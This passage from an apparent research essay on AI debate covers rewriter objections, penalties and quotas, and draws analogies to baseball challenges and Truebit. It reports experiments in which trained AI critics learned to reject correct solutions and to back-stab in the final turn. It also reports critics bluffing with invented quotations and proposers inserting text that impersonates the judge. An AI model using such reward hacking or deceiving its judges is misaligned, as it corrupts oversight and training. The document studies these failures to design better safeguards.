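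The proof concerns idealised debaters, so it can't predict how much real ones would leak, but the principle still applies to objections. If A objects slightly more often to passages from which the rewriter removed a boast, one objection reveals almost nothing, but the pattern over a long debate might reveal a lot. This could happen even if every objection were valid, as long as A could choose which errors to contest. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a persistent deviation over several rounds. Similarly, an auditor could check a debater's objections as a group.

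### How many bits each kind of objection allows

Whatever the debaters do, the leak in bits can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things the judge might see. If the judge sees a yes-or-no ruling on each of six turns, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences, so the rulings carry at most 6 bits in total. If the judge instead sees which of eight permitted corrections the debater chose, each turn carries at most 3 bits.

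| What the judge sees on each turn | Possibilities | Most bits per turn | Most bits over six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| No objection, sustained or rejected | 3 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| One of eight permitted corrections | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| An objection of 200 lower-case letters and spaces | 27²⁰⁰ | 951 | about 5,700 |

The count in the second row depends on which outcomes the judge can tell apart. In practice, many turns would draw no objection, and if the judge can distinguish this from a rejected objection, each turn has three possible outcomes (no objection, a rejected objection or an upheld one). If both debaters can object to the same turn and the judge sees the result for each, there are nine, which allows up to 3.2 bits per turn.

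The figure for free text is a large overestimate, because most strings of 200 letters are gibberish, but it does mean that free text has no usefully small limit. A 200-letter objection can repeat "nobody serious disputes this" several times. A tighter word limit, like the ones some debate experiments set for critics, would reduce the volume but still leave room for a short boast.

All these figures are ceilings. If the adjudicator corrects every error in the same way, whatever rhetoric surrounded it, the corrections may leak nothing.

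### Why a few bits can still persuade

A limit on bits restricts how much of the rhetoric a judge could reconstruct, but not how far the judge's opinion could move, since the verdict is only one bit.

Suppose a judge thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. The judge also believes that a debater who is right gets an objection sustained in 60% of debates, and a debater who is wrong gets one sustained in 30%. If the judge learns that the adjudicator has sustained an objection from A, the judge's probability that A is right rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%.

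Even if the judge's beliefs were accurate, knowing whether A had an objection sustained would provide only about 0.07 bits of information, on average, about who was right. Yet it moved the judge by 17 points in this case, about twice the average shift in the detective debates. The beliefs could easily be wrong, because the rewriter's mistakes may have nothing to do with which debater is right. The whole 17-point shift would then be an error, even though the judge had seen none of A's words.

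A low bit count therefore helps rule out long quotations and elaborate codes, but the developer still has to test whether the few remaining signals affect decisions.

### Sealed objections, fixed categories and a second rewrite

The most direct protection is to seal the objections so that the judge reads only the final text, much as a court hears a challenge out of the jury's presence. If the judge never sees the first rendering, an objection can influence the judge only through the correction itself. The timing should also be uniform, since a pause after one of A's turns would reveal that someone had objected.

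The disadvantage of sealing is that the judge doesn't know which passages the debaters dispute, so the judge can't read them more carefully or notice a bad ruling. In a debate that depends on exact words, the judge has to trust the adjudicator completely.

Fixed error categories limit what a debater can write in an objection. The debater might state only whether the rendering added, dropped or changed something, and whether that was a claim, a qualification, a piece of evidence or an inference. That gives twelve possible objections, so each carries at most 3.6 bits. Letting the debater also point to one of eight sentences raises the limit to 6.6 bits.

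Categories work well for simple errors. If A marks a sentence as missing a qualification, the adjudicator can compare it with the original and find "in patients over 65". Categories work badly for a phrase like "chiefly in patients over 65", where the debaters may disagree about what the original meant. A category also doesn't show the judge the exact words. If the judge can see the category, "dropped qualification" still suggests that A was more careful than the rewrite implied.

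A second rewrite can remove rhetoric from the correction. The debater may propose its own wording, which the rewriter then restates in plain prose, so that "established beyond doubt" becomes "found". But the rewriter may repeat its original mistake, such as dropping the age limit as clutter, and each rewrite gives it another chance to replace a word that the judge needs.

This is another reason, besides the failed corrections on Habermolt, for the adjudicator to check corrected passages. If the second attempt is still wrong, the adjudicator could insert the missing words itself.

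These methods can be combined. Debaters could file sealed objections using fixed categories, adding a short explanation for the adjudicator when no category fits. The rewriter would restate any correction, and the adjudicator would check the result. This seems the best default because the debaters' free text would reach only the adjudicator, which doesn't decide the debate.

An exception would be needed when the judge must see the exact words. If A's use of "chiefly" is ambiguous, the adjudicator could choose the shortest phrase that preserves the ambiguity and have the rewriter place it in a plain sentence:

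> The trial found that the drug cut deaths by about a third, "chiefly in patients over 65".

The adjudicator should choose the phrase because A would have a reason to choose a longer and more flattering one. No method can keep rhetoric from the judge if the necessary words are themselves rhetorical. In a debate about whether A insulted its critics, for instance, the judge would have to read the insult, and the developer would have to accept that some rhetoric gets through.

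### A test with four versions of each debate

An experiment could measure these effects by randomly assigning judges to four groups, or arms. All four groups would judge the same debates, on questions with known answers.

| Arm | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Original | The debaters' own turns |
| Neutral | The renderings, with no right to object |
| Sealed | The renderings after corrections, with no sign that anyone objected |
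| Visible | The same corrected renderings, plus the objections and rulings |

Comparing the original and neutral arms would measure the effect of the rewriter, including any errors it makes. The neutral and sealed arms differ only in the corrections. The sealed and visible arms use the same renderings, so any difference between them would come from seeing the objections.

The detective format would be a good starting point, with some changes. The manipulations should alter only style, and both sides' turns should go through the same screening. Opponents should be able to answer each other's actual words. Each side should speak first in half of the debates about each mystery, and the experiment should use many more than four mysteries.

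As in the original experiment, the rhetoric should support the right side half the time and the wrong side the other half. The researchers could then measure both accuracy and the shift towards the side the rhetoric supports. They need both, because rhetoric that helps each side equally could leave average accuracy unchanged while making many individual decisions worse.

The experimenters could also test more directly whether the objections reveal the removed rhetoric to judges. After the verdict, each judge would see eight phrases and guess which one the rewriter had removed from a debater's turn. If judges in the visible arm guessed correctly more often than those in the sealed arm, the objections had revealed something about the rhetoric.

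The experiment would have to be large. If the original debates shift judges by 8.6 points and the neutral text removes the shift entirely, about 500 judges per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the neutral text removed only half the shift, the experiment would need about 2,000 judges per arm. These are rough estimates that ignore differences between mysteries. The effect of visible objections could be even smaller. AI judges would be much cheaper, but their results might not apply to people.

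The first version of the test should use the same objections in the sealed and visible arms, to isolate how judges respond to seeing them. A second version should train debaters separately under each rule, because a debater that knows the judge will read its objections has a reason to write them to persuade the judge.

If visible objections improved accuracy, perhaps because judges read disputed passages more carefully, sealing them would be a mistake despite the leak. If the sealed arm were no more accurate than the neutral arm, the rewriter's errors would probably be too rare or too minor to justify a right to object.

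## Debate training on mathematics: critics that learn to object to everything

In two experiments from 2026, training rewarded a model for complaining persuasively. In both, a proposer wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic assessed it, and an AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Neither experiment used a rewriter, but the critic was in much the same position as a debater who can object to renderings and cares only about winning. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could tell which complaints were unfounded.

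### A critic that condemned correct solutions

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses the smaller experiment as concurrent work by Wells and colleagues. The experiment used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both proposer and critic. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The longer version of the debate had four turns.

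1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic responds to it.
3. The proposer answers the critic.
4. The critic replies, and the judge then rules on the solution.

A shorter version stopped after the second turn. The critic therefore had the last word in both.

Two other runs had no critic. One rewarded the proposer for convincing the judge, and the other rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. The researchers expected debate to do better than the first and worse than the second, and with the weak judge it did. When they used the debaters' own model as the judge, all the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

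The proposer's answers improved, but the weak judge's rulings got worse. In the longer version, the share of correct rulings fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The stronger judge's rulings worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to call every solution inadequate, in strong and repetitive language. In the longer debates it also learned to write at first that the proposal appeared correct and then declare it "INCORRECT" in the fourth and final turn, a tactic the researchers call a back-stab. This left the proposer with nothing to rebut in the third turn and no chance to reply after the fourth.

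The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because training compared eight attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt by how far it beat their average. If the critic's objections led the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions would still score higher on average than wrong ones. Training would therefore still favour them, even though the judge rejected most of them.

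The improvement in accuracy is tentative because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer alone. The spurious critiques are better established, since they appeared with both judges and the rules give a clear reason for them.

### No reward for honesty, and the last word

The researchers blamed two features of the rules. The first was that the critic had no incentive to be honest. As with objections under OpenAI's 2019 rules, an attack that usually fails can still earn more reward on average than approval, so training reinforces it.

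The second is that the critic spoke last. It could adapt its final attack to everything the proposer had written, and the proposer couldn't respond.

They suggested a fix for each failure. The critic could receive a large penalty if the proposer showed that a critique was spurious, and both sides could write their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either fix, and they warned that fixing one failure might only expose a subtler one.

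This penalty, like those in the revised OpenAI rules, needs a reliable judge. A critic that can persuade a weak judge to reject a correct solution can probably also persuade it that the critique was fair.

If both sides wrote their final statements simultaneously, the critic couldn't tailor its statement to the proposer's. But it could still approve the solution in its first turn and attack it in its final statement, which the proposer wouldn't see before writing its own. A rule against raising new complaints in the final turn would address this more directly.

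### A harder test at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports the larger experiment. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and the judge could solve only about two-thirds of them on its own.

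In the main version, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote one critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the fraction r of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. Only a comparison run used the true answers for training, rewarding the proposer for matching them.

| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer's answers on unseen problems |
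|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on true answers ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)), a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with debate, and had only one run with true answers.

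The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving opponent, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the proposer's accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

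The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if its rulings are unrelated to the truth. It is more informative than accuracy because, if three-quarters of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be right 75% of the time without detecting any errors. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

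### What the word limits did

The good result depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary training runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed during these runs.

The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at greater length. Debates became balanced again under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

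The limits didn't make the critic honest. The standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training, but late in training it rarely conceded anything. A prompt that asked for the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour. Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic would look for flaws even in correct work didn't discourage the critic either.

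The critic made some good complaints about steps the proposer had skipped and claims it hadn't justified. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the critic received a share of the reward for those.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes an example of each kind of complaint. In one debate, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers, and it based its answer on a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

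In another, the proposer correctly found when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. It separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer.

Some real errors take longer to explain than the word limits allow. The researchers worry that a critic with so few words can't describe a subtle mistake clearly or with the right nuance, and that the judge may then miss it. They don't report how many errors went unexplained for this reason, so it's hard to know how serious the problem is.

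### Weaker judges and a right of reply

The team also tried a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. A word limit doesn't prevent lying, since a false quotation can be short.

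With a rebuttal from the proposer, the judge's rulings deteriorated less during training, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In one of these debates, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a step in the proposer's calculus. The proposer explained why the step was standard, and the judge sided with the proposer.

The rebuttal gave the proposer the last word, which the critic had in the Qwen experiment's four-turn debates. The rebuttal also gave the judge more information, so the benefit may not have come from the order of speaking. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

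### Knowing the answer is easier than convincing the judge

A critic might make bad complaints because it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, the researchers stopped training the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers in two ways.

In one run, the critic acted as the judge and earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution. It learned this reasonably well, including on unseen problems. In the other run, it earned a reward for persuading the usual judge to reach the right verdict, either by attacking a wrong solution or by defending a correct one, and it improved only slowly.

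The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors, but it struggled to turn that knowledge into arguments the judge accepted. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too resistant to changing its initial judgement. They didn't investigate which. The two reward curves also aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ. But the result suggests that extra mathematical ability alone wouldn't have stopped the bad complaints.

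### Why the two experiments ended differently

The judge became much less reliable in one experiment and stayed fairly reliable in the other. Several differences could explain this.

| | Qwen experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The model had largely mastered them | Hard enough to leave room for improvement |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Maximum length of a critique | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words | 50, 100 or 150 words |
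| Who spoke last | The critic | The critic, or the proposer if there was a rebuttal |
| The judge's rulings during training | Became much less reliable | Stayed reliable for much longer |

The DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Their model still had mathematics to learn, whereas Qwen could already solve most of its problems. This difference probably affected the critic as well as the proposer. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so the easiest way to win more debates is to become more persuasive.

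But problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge on hard problems until the team limited the critic's words. The judge's ability matters too, since the weakened judge fell for bluffs despite the limit. Giving the critic the last word is less likely to be the main cause, because the critic also had it in DeepMind's main version.

The experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, a critic rewarded only for rejections learned to attack whatever it read, and the experiments differed mostly in how much damage this did. Nobody has yet varied the problems, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributed to that difference.

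### Whether the critic needs training at all

If training teaches a critic bad habits, one alternative is to use an untrained critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested something close to this on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. It then imitated the effect of training by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered those ratings most.

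Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. The main analysis covered only 28 questions and didn't rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

The DeepMind team reached a different conclusion. In its preliminary runs, results with a fixed critic were no better than with none, which suggested that the critic has to keep learning alongside the proposer. The disagreement may arise because selecting from a fixed set of solutions puts less pressure on a critic than thousands of rounds of training, during which the proposer can discover tricks the critic has never seen. However, the tasks and models also differed.

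### What this suggests for objections to renderings

Neither experiment tested objections to a rewrite, so applying the results to rewrites is an inference. A debater rewarded only for winning will probably object whenever an objection improves its chances, and telling it to object only to real errors probably won't help for long. In the drug debate, A could complain that a perfectly faithful rewrite "fails to convey the force of the evidence". If such complaints carry no penalty and succeed even occasionally, training will encourage them.

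Spurious objections to a rewriter's renderings would do more harm than spurious critiques did in mathematics. The DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and accepts that the critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to write better solutions.

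In the mathematics experiments, an unfairly harsh judge could still train a good proposer if it ranked correct solutions above wrong ones. But in a debate with a rewriter, the adjudicator has to get each ruling right, because its rulings change the text that the judge reads. If it sustains a spurious objection, it replaces a faithful rendering with an inaccurate one.

The adjudicator, however, has an easier job than the judges in these experiments. Those judges had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even after finding a mistake in the reasoning they might have had to solve the problem themselves. The adjudicator only has to compare two short passages, and a program can catch invented quotations by searching the original turn. Spurious objections to renderings should therefore fail more often than spurious critiques did, although this needs testing.

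The way the adjudicator combines its votes could also discourage quibbles. Suppose it votes eight times, and a quibble has a one-in-eight chance of winning each vote. If the debater's reward is its share of the votes, the quibble earns 12.5% of the full reward on average. If the debater needs at least five of the eight votes to earn anything, the quibble succeeds only about once in 800 attempts, assuming the votes are independent. Eight copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the quibble would succeed more often than that, but a majority rule would still encourage weak objections less than a reward based on vote share.

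The last-word problem also has a fairly simple solution. A debater should have to state its whole objection at once. The rewriter could then reply before the ruling, as a court interpreter may, and the debater could not add new complaints after that. This would prevent a back-stab within the objection process, though the rewriter would also need a word limit so that it didn't gain the same advantage.

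### How short an objection can be

A short form should be less of a drawback for renderings than it was for mathematics, because most valid objections would probably fit within 50 words. Objecting that the rewriter dropped "in patients over 65" takes only a few words. In the earlier example, the rendering mentions that the trial "included patients over 65" but wrongly implies that the result covered everyone. Even that error takes only a sentence or two to explain.

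Some valid objections wouldn't fit a form that allows only one short complaint about one passage. Suppose the rewriter makes A sound slightly more certain in each of six sentences, changing "suggests" to "indicates" in one and "usually" to "generally" in another. Each change might be too small to count as a misrendering, but together they could turn a cautious argument into a confident one.

One compromise is to start with a short form and let the adjudicator ask for more detail when it can't decide. The debater could then explain a subtle error but couldn't overwhelm the adjudicator with a long argument from the start. Only the adjudicator should see the extra text, for the same reason that only it should see the objection.

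The number of objections matters as well as their length. Arcadia Alignment noticed that critics without private reasoning often listed several errors that didn't exist before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious of the real one too. A debater that objects to everything could make the adjudicator doubt its valid objections. Private reasoning would let the debater discard invalid objections before raising them. Using a fresh copy of the adjudicator for each objection would also help, because the copy wouldn't know how many earlier ones had failed.

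### Rewarding accuracy instead of persuasion

Word limits and better procedures still leave the debater with a reason to make spurious objections. The runs with true answers suggest a more direct approach: rewarding the objector for being right. This could be easier for renderings than for many other tasks, because a developer could take faithful renderings that people had checked, introduce errors into some, and reward a model for objecting only to the altered passages.

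The model would learn to classify, which the DeepMind critic did fairly well, and its reward wouldn't depend on persuading an unreliable judge. It might become good at finding the kinds of error the developer planted but still miss others, so the training set would also need real mistakes by the rewriter.

If the same model also earned a reward for winning debates, the two rewards could conflict. A debater might recognise a faithful rendering and object anyway, just as the critic learned to ignore its instruction to be honest. A separate checker with no stake in the debate would avoid this conflict, but it would lack the debater's incentive to search hard for errors that hurt the debater's case. The DeepMind results with fixed critics are a reason to be cautious about giving up that incentive.

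Debaters could keep the right to object if they were penalized for spurious objections, though the penalty would have to be large enough to deter bluffs and small enough not to deter valid objections. The objector's ability also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

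## Limited challenges and forfeited deposits: baseball and Truebit

Whether a penalty for failed objections can deter bluffs without silencing valid ones depends largely on how well the adjudicator tells the two apart. Major League Baseball and Truebit, a system for checking computations on a blockchain, both penalize failed challenges. Baseball limits how many challenges a team can lose, and Truebit takes the challenger's deposit.

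### How large the penalty should be

Let g be the rise in a debater's chance of winning if the adjudicator sustains its objection, and c the loss if the adjudicator rejects it. The loss could be a deduction from the debater's training reward, on a scale where c = 0.05 costs as much as a five-point fall in the chance of winning. If the objection succeeds with probability q, the debater's average gain is

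qg − (1 − q)c,

which is positive when q is greater than c/(g + c).

Suppose that g is 0.10 and that the adjudicator sustains 80% of valid objections and 20% of spurious ones. On average, a debater loses by raising spurious objections once the penalty c is above 0.025, and by raising valid ones once it is above 0.40. A developer could pick almost any penalty in between. If the adjudicator sustains 60% of valid objections and 40% of spurious ones, the penalty has to fall between about 0.067 and 0.15.

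A single flat penalty works poorly because some turns matter more than others. With the better adjudicator and a penalty of 0.10, suppose restoring the word "about" would raise A's chance of winning by only 0.01. A valid objection then loses A 0.012 on average, so A lets the error stand. If instead the whole debate depends on one sentence, and a successful objection would raise A's chance of winning by 0.50 (g = 0.50), a spurious objection gains A 0.02 on average, so A bluffs.

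| The adjudicator sustains | Penalties that work when g = 0.10 | How far stakes can vary under one flat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of valid and 20% of spurious objections | 0.025 to 0.40 | The highest can be up to 16 times the lowest |
| 60% of valid and 40% of spurious objections | 0.067 to 0.15 | The highest can be up to 2.25 times the lowest |

These ranges are optimistic because they assume that valid and spurious objections are worth the same to a debater. The value of a valid objection depends on the mistake the rewriter happened to make, but a debater can choose the spurious objection that would gain the most. Suppose a valid objection is worth 0.03 and a spurious one 0.15. With the weaker adjudicator, no penalty would work, because it would have to be above 0.10 to deter the spurious objection and below 0.045 to keep the valid one worth making.

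Scaling the penalty to the stakes would be better. With an AI judge, the developer could show the existing rendering to one fresh copy of the judge and the debater's proposed correction to another, then set the penalty at a multiple of the difference between their verdicts. This would be expensive with human judges.

If the judge can see objections, the penalty must be higher, because a debater may gain something even from a rejected objection, for instance by quoting the rhetoric the rewriter removed. Call this gain b, and suppose the debater gets it whatever the ruling. To deter spurious objections, c must now be at least (qg + b)/(1 − q). With the weaker adjudicator, a b of 0.02 raises the minimum penalty from 0.067 to 0.10. A b of 0.05 raises it to 0.15, which is the most that a debater with a plain, valid objection would risk. If b is any larger, no penalty can deter spurious objections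 without also deterring plain, valid ones. Sealing objections from the judge therefore makes penalties easier to set, as well as keeping rhetoric out.

### Baseball's two challenges

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate decides whether it passed through the strike zone (a strike, which helps the pitcher's team) or missed it (a ball, which helps the batter's). Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge these calls, and a ball-tracking system decides who was right. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* sets out most of the rules.

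- Each team starts the game with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails.
- Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. Managers, coaches and other players may not be involved.
- The player has to decide at once.
- A team that has run out gets one more challenge for each extra inning.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and 54% succeeded, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the season up to mid-June.

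| Who challenged, or when | Share of challenges that succeeded | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 59% | Full season |
| Batters | 49% | Full season |
| Pitchers | 40% | Full season |
| Innings 1 to 3 | 61% | Full season |
| Ninth inning | 40% | Full season |
| First pitch to a batter | 58.9% | To mid-June |
| Three balls and two strikes | 38.3% | To mid-June |
| Ninth inning, two challenges left | 36.3% | To mid-June |
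| Ninth inning, one challenge left | 45.7% | To mid-June |

Catchers probably do best because crouching directly behind the plate gives them the clearest view. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* adds that batters sometimes challenge out of frustration.

The differences between situations fit the formula for penalties. With three balls and two strikes, the next call ends the batter's turn unless the batter hits the ball, so g is large and a player can reasonably accept worse odds. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have." Baseball Reference also sorts challenges into five groups by how much the play could affect the game's outcome. The success rate was lowest in the most important situations, at 46.5%, but it showed no clear trend across the other four groups, ranging from about 51%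 to 57%.

Losing a challenge also matters less late in a game. A team that wastes one in the first inning may need it later, but an unused challenge is worth nothing once the game ends. Players therefore take more chances in the ninth inning, and even more if they have a challenge to spare.

### What a quota does that a penalty does not

The developer has to choose the size of a penalty, c. Under a quota, a failed objection instead uses up a chance to correct something worse later, and the debater can estimate for itself how much that chance matters. It matters more when the debater expects serious errors ahead, so nobody has to calculate the stakes of each turn.

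A quota also limits the damage from spurious objections. With a penalty alone, a debater can gain from making a hundred of them if the developer sets the penalty too low. Under baseball's rule, a debater that objected to everything, as the critics in the mathematics experiments learned to do, would have to stop after two rejections. The rule would also limit how much rhetoric could reach the judge through rejected objections.

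The quota's main weakness is that a debater with two objections left on its last turn has nothing to lose by using them, just as baseball teams gamble on challenges in the ninth inning. A small penalty on top of the quota would discourage this.

A right to challenge can also reward skill at challenging, which may have little to do with who deserves to win. KSL reports an estimate that the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season while Cleveland lost 13.4, even though Cleveland reached the playoffs. If the debater with the wrong answer were better at choosing objections, the right to object could make the judge's decisions worse.

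### How small errors use up a quota

A team can run out of challenges early. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) describes a game in which the Boston Red Sox had lost both of theirs by the end of the third inning. Their opponents, the Reds, won all five challenges they made.

The same could happen to a debater that objects only to real errors, because the adjudicator will sometimes rule wrongly. If a valid objection succeeds with probability v, a debater that is allowed two failed challenges will win 2v/(1 − v) objections on average before it runs out. That is eight objections if v is 80%, but only three if v is 60%. Suppose the rewriter makes twelve small errors that hurt A, and A objects to each in turn. Even if v is 80%, there is a 68% chance that A will have lost both challenges before it reaches the twelfth error. If successful objections also counted against the quota,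 A could contest only two of the twelve errors.

A would probably save its objections for serious errors and leave the small ones uncorrected, but a dozen slight changes in certainty can alter an argument. Baseball teams leave many errors uncorrected even when they have challenges left. Baseball Savant's *abs challenges* estimates the total value of the wrong calls a player could have challenged while his team was still allowed to. The average catcher captured only 40% of that value. One batter, Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay, came to the plate 686 times without challenging a call.

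Debaters should do better than this, since they have more than a second or two to compare two written passages. The rules could also be more generous. An objection that a program can confirm, such as a missing number, needn't count against the quota. One objection could also cover several errors of the same kind. For example, if the rewriter made six sentences more certain, A could use one objection for all six.

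### Truebit's deposits and narrowing disputes

Truebit handles computations too large for a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, a major blockchain, each computer repeats every calculation. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) proposed that one paid participant, the solver, do a large calculation alone. Anyone else could check the answer and challenge it.

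The computers that maintain the blockchain act as judges. They can check only very small calculations, so the challenger and the solver have to narrow their disagreement.

1. The solver divides the computation into, for example, ten equal stretches. It publishes a short code for the state of the computation at the end of each stretch. Any change to the state would almost certainly change the code.
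2. The challenger, which has run the same computation, identifies the first code that differs from its own.
3. The solver divides the stretch before that code into ten, and the process repeats.
4. When a single step is left, the judges carry it out and see who was right.

If each round divides the remaining steps into ten stretches, six rounds are enough to find the disputed step among a million. The early debate rules narrowed disputes in a similar way, but the final question in a debate could still require judgment.

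In Truebit, solvers and challengers both put down deposits. A challenger who loses forfeits the whole deposit, half to the solver and half to a common fund. When a solver loses, no more than half of its deposit goes to the challengers. Otherwise one person could open two accounts, submit a wrong answer from one, challenge it from the other and get the money back.

Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example of a deposit that is too small. If a solver deposits 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and the expected prize for finding an error is 1,000 ETH, the solver could submit a false answer, challenge their own answer and make 990 ETH. They therefore require deposits to exceed the expected prize for the task plus the cost of a dispute. They also acknowledge that a false answer may be worth far more to somebody outside the system, so they let the person who sets the task demand a larger deposit.

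### The verifier's dilemma

Deposits discourage bad challenges, but they don't give anyone a reason to look for errors. If solvers are nearly always right, a person who checks their work spends money on computation and hardly ever finds a mistake. Sensible people then stop checking, and a dishonest solver can get away with a false answer. This is a form of the verifier's dilemma.

Paying people to check doesn't solve the problem, because they can take the money without looking. A bounty for each error has little effect if nobody expects to find one. Truebit therefore combined a bounty with planted errors, on average in one task out of every thousand.

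Planting an error without anyone knowing in advance is difficult. The solver first commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, by publishing a code for each. A secret number that the solver chose earlier, combined with data from the next block of the ledger, then determines whether the task gets a planted error. If it does, the solver presents the incorrect answer, which checkers can't distinguish from an ordinary one until they have decided whether to challenge. The solver then reveals the secret number to prove that the rules required the error, and publishes the correct answer.

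The prize has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. At one planted error per thousand tasks, it must be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. To fund it, Teutsch and Reitwießner expected to tax each task at 500% to 5,000% of its cost. The prize also halves with every additional challenger, to stop one person from claiming several shares under different names.

### Whether the scheme held up

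Reviewers soon found ways to get around the planted errors. A solver could publish its secret number early to show that its answer contained no planted error, which would leave checkers little reason to look at it. The designers added a penalty for early disclosure and a reward for reporting it. A solver with a planted error could also submit two wrong answers, since nobody would earn a large prize for checking the second. The revised rules make checkers decide on both answers before they know which one the solver will present.

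One of the original designers then proposed dropping planted errors. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, argued that checkers couldn't predict whether taking part would be profitable. They suggested paying two or more randomly chosen solvers to do the same task, each with proof that it had done the work independently. An attacker that controlled a sixth of the solvers would control both chosen solvers at most 2.8% of the time. If three were chosen, it would control all of them less than 0.5% of the time. Koch and Reitwießner thought only experience could show which version was better.

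Planted errors are a promising idea, but there appears to be no public record of how they worked in live use. Truebit lost about $26.6 million in January 2026. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers used an old contract to buy Truebit's tokens far too cheaply. The loss therefore gives no evidence about the checkers.

Later systems have kept deposits and open challenges. The most important are optimistic rollups, which process transactions off the main blockchain and post the results to it. The blockchain accepts each result unless somebody disputes it, usually within a week. Arbitrum, one of the two largest rollups, has used a dispute system called BoLD on Ethereum since February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false result past BoLD could steal about $10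 billion.

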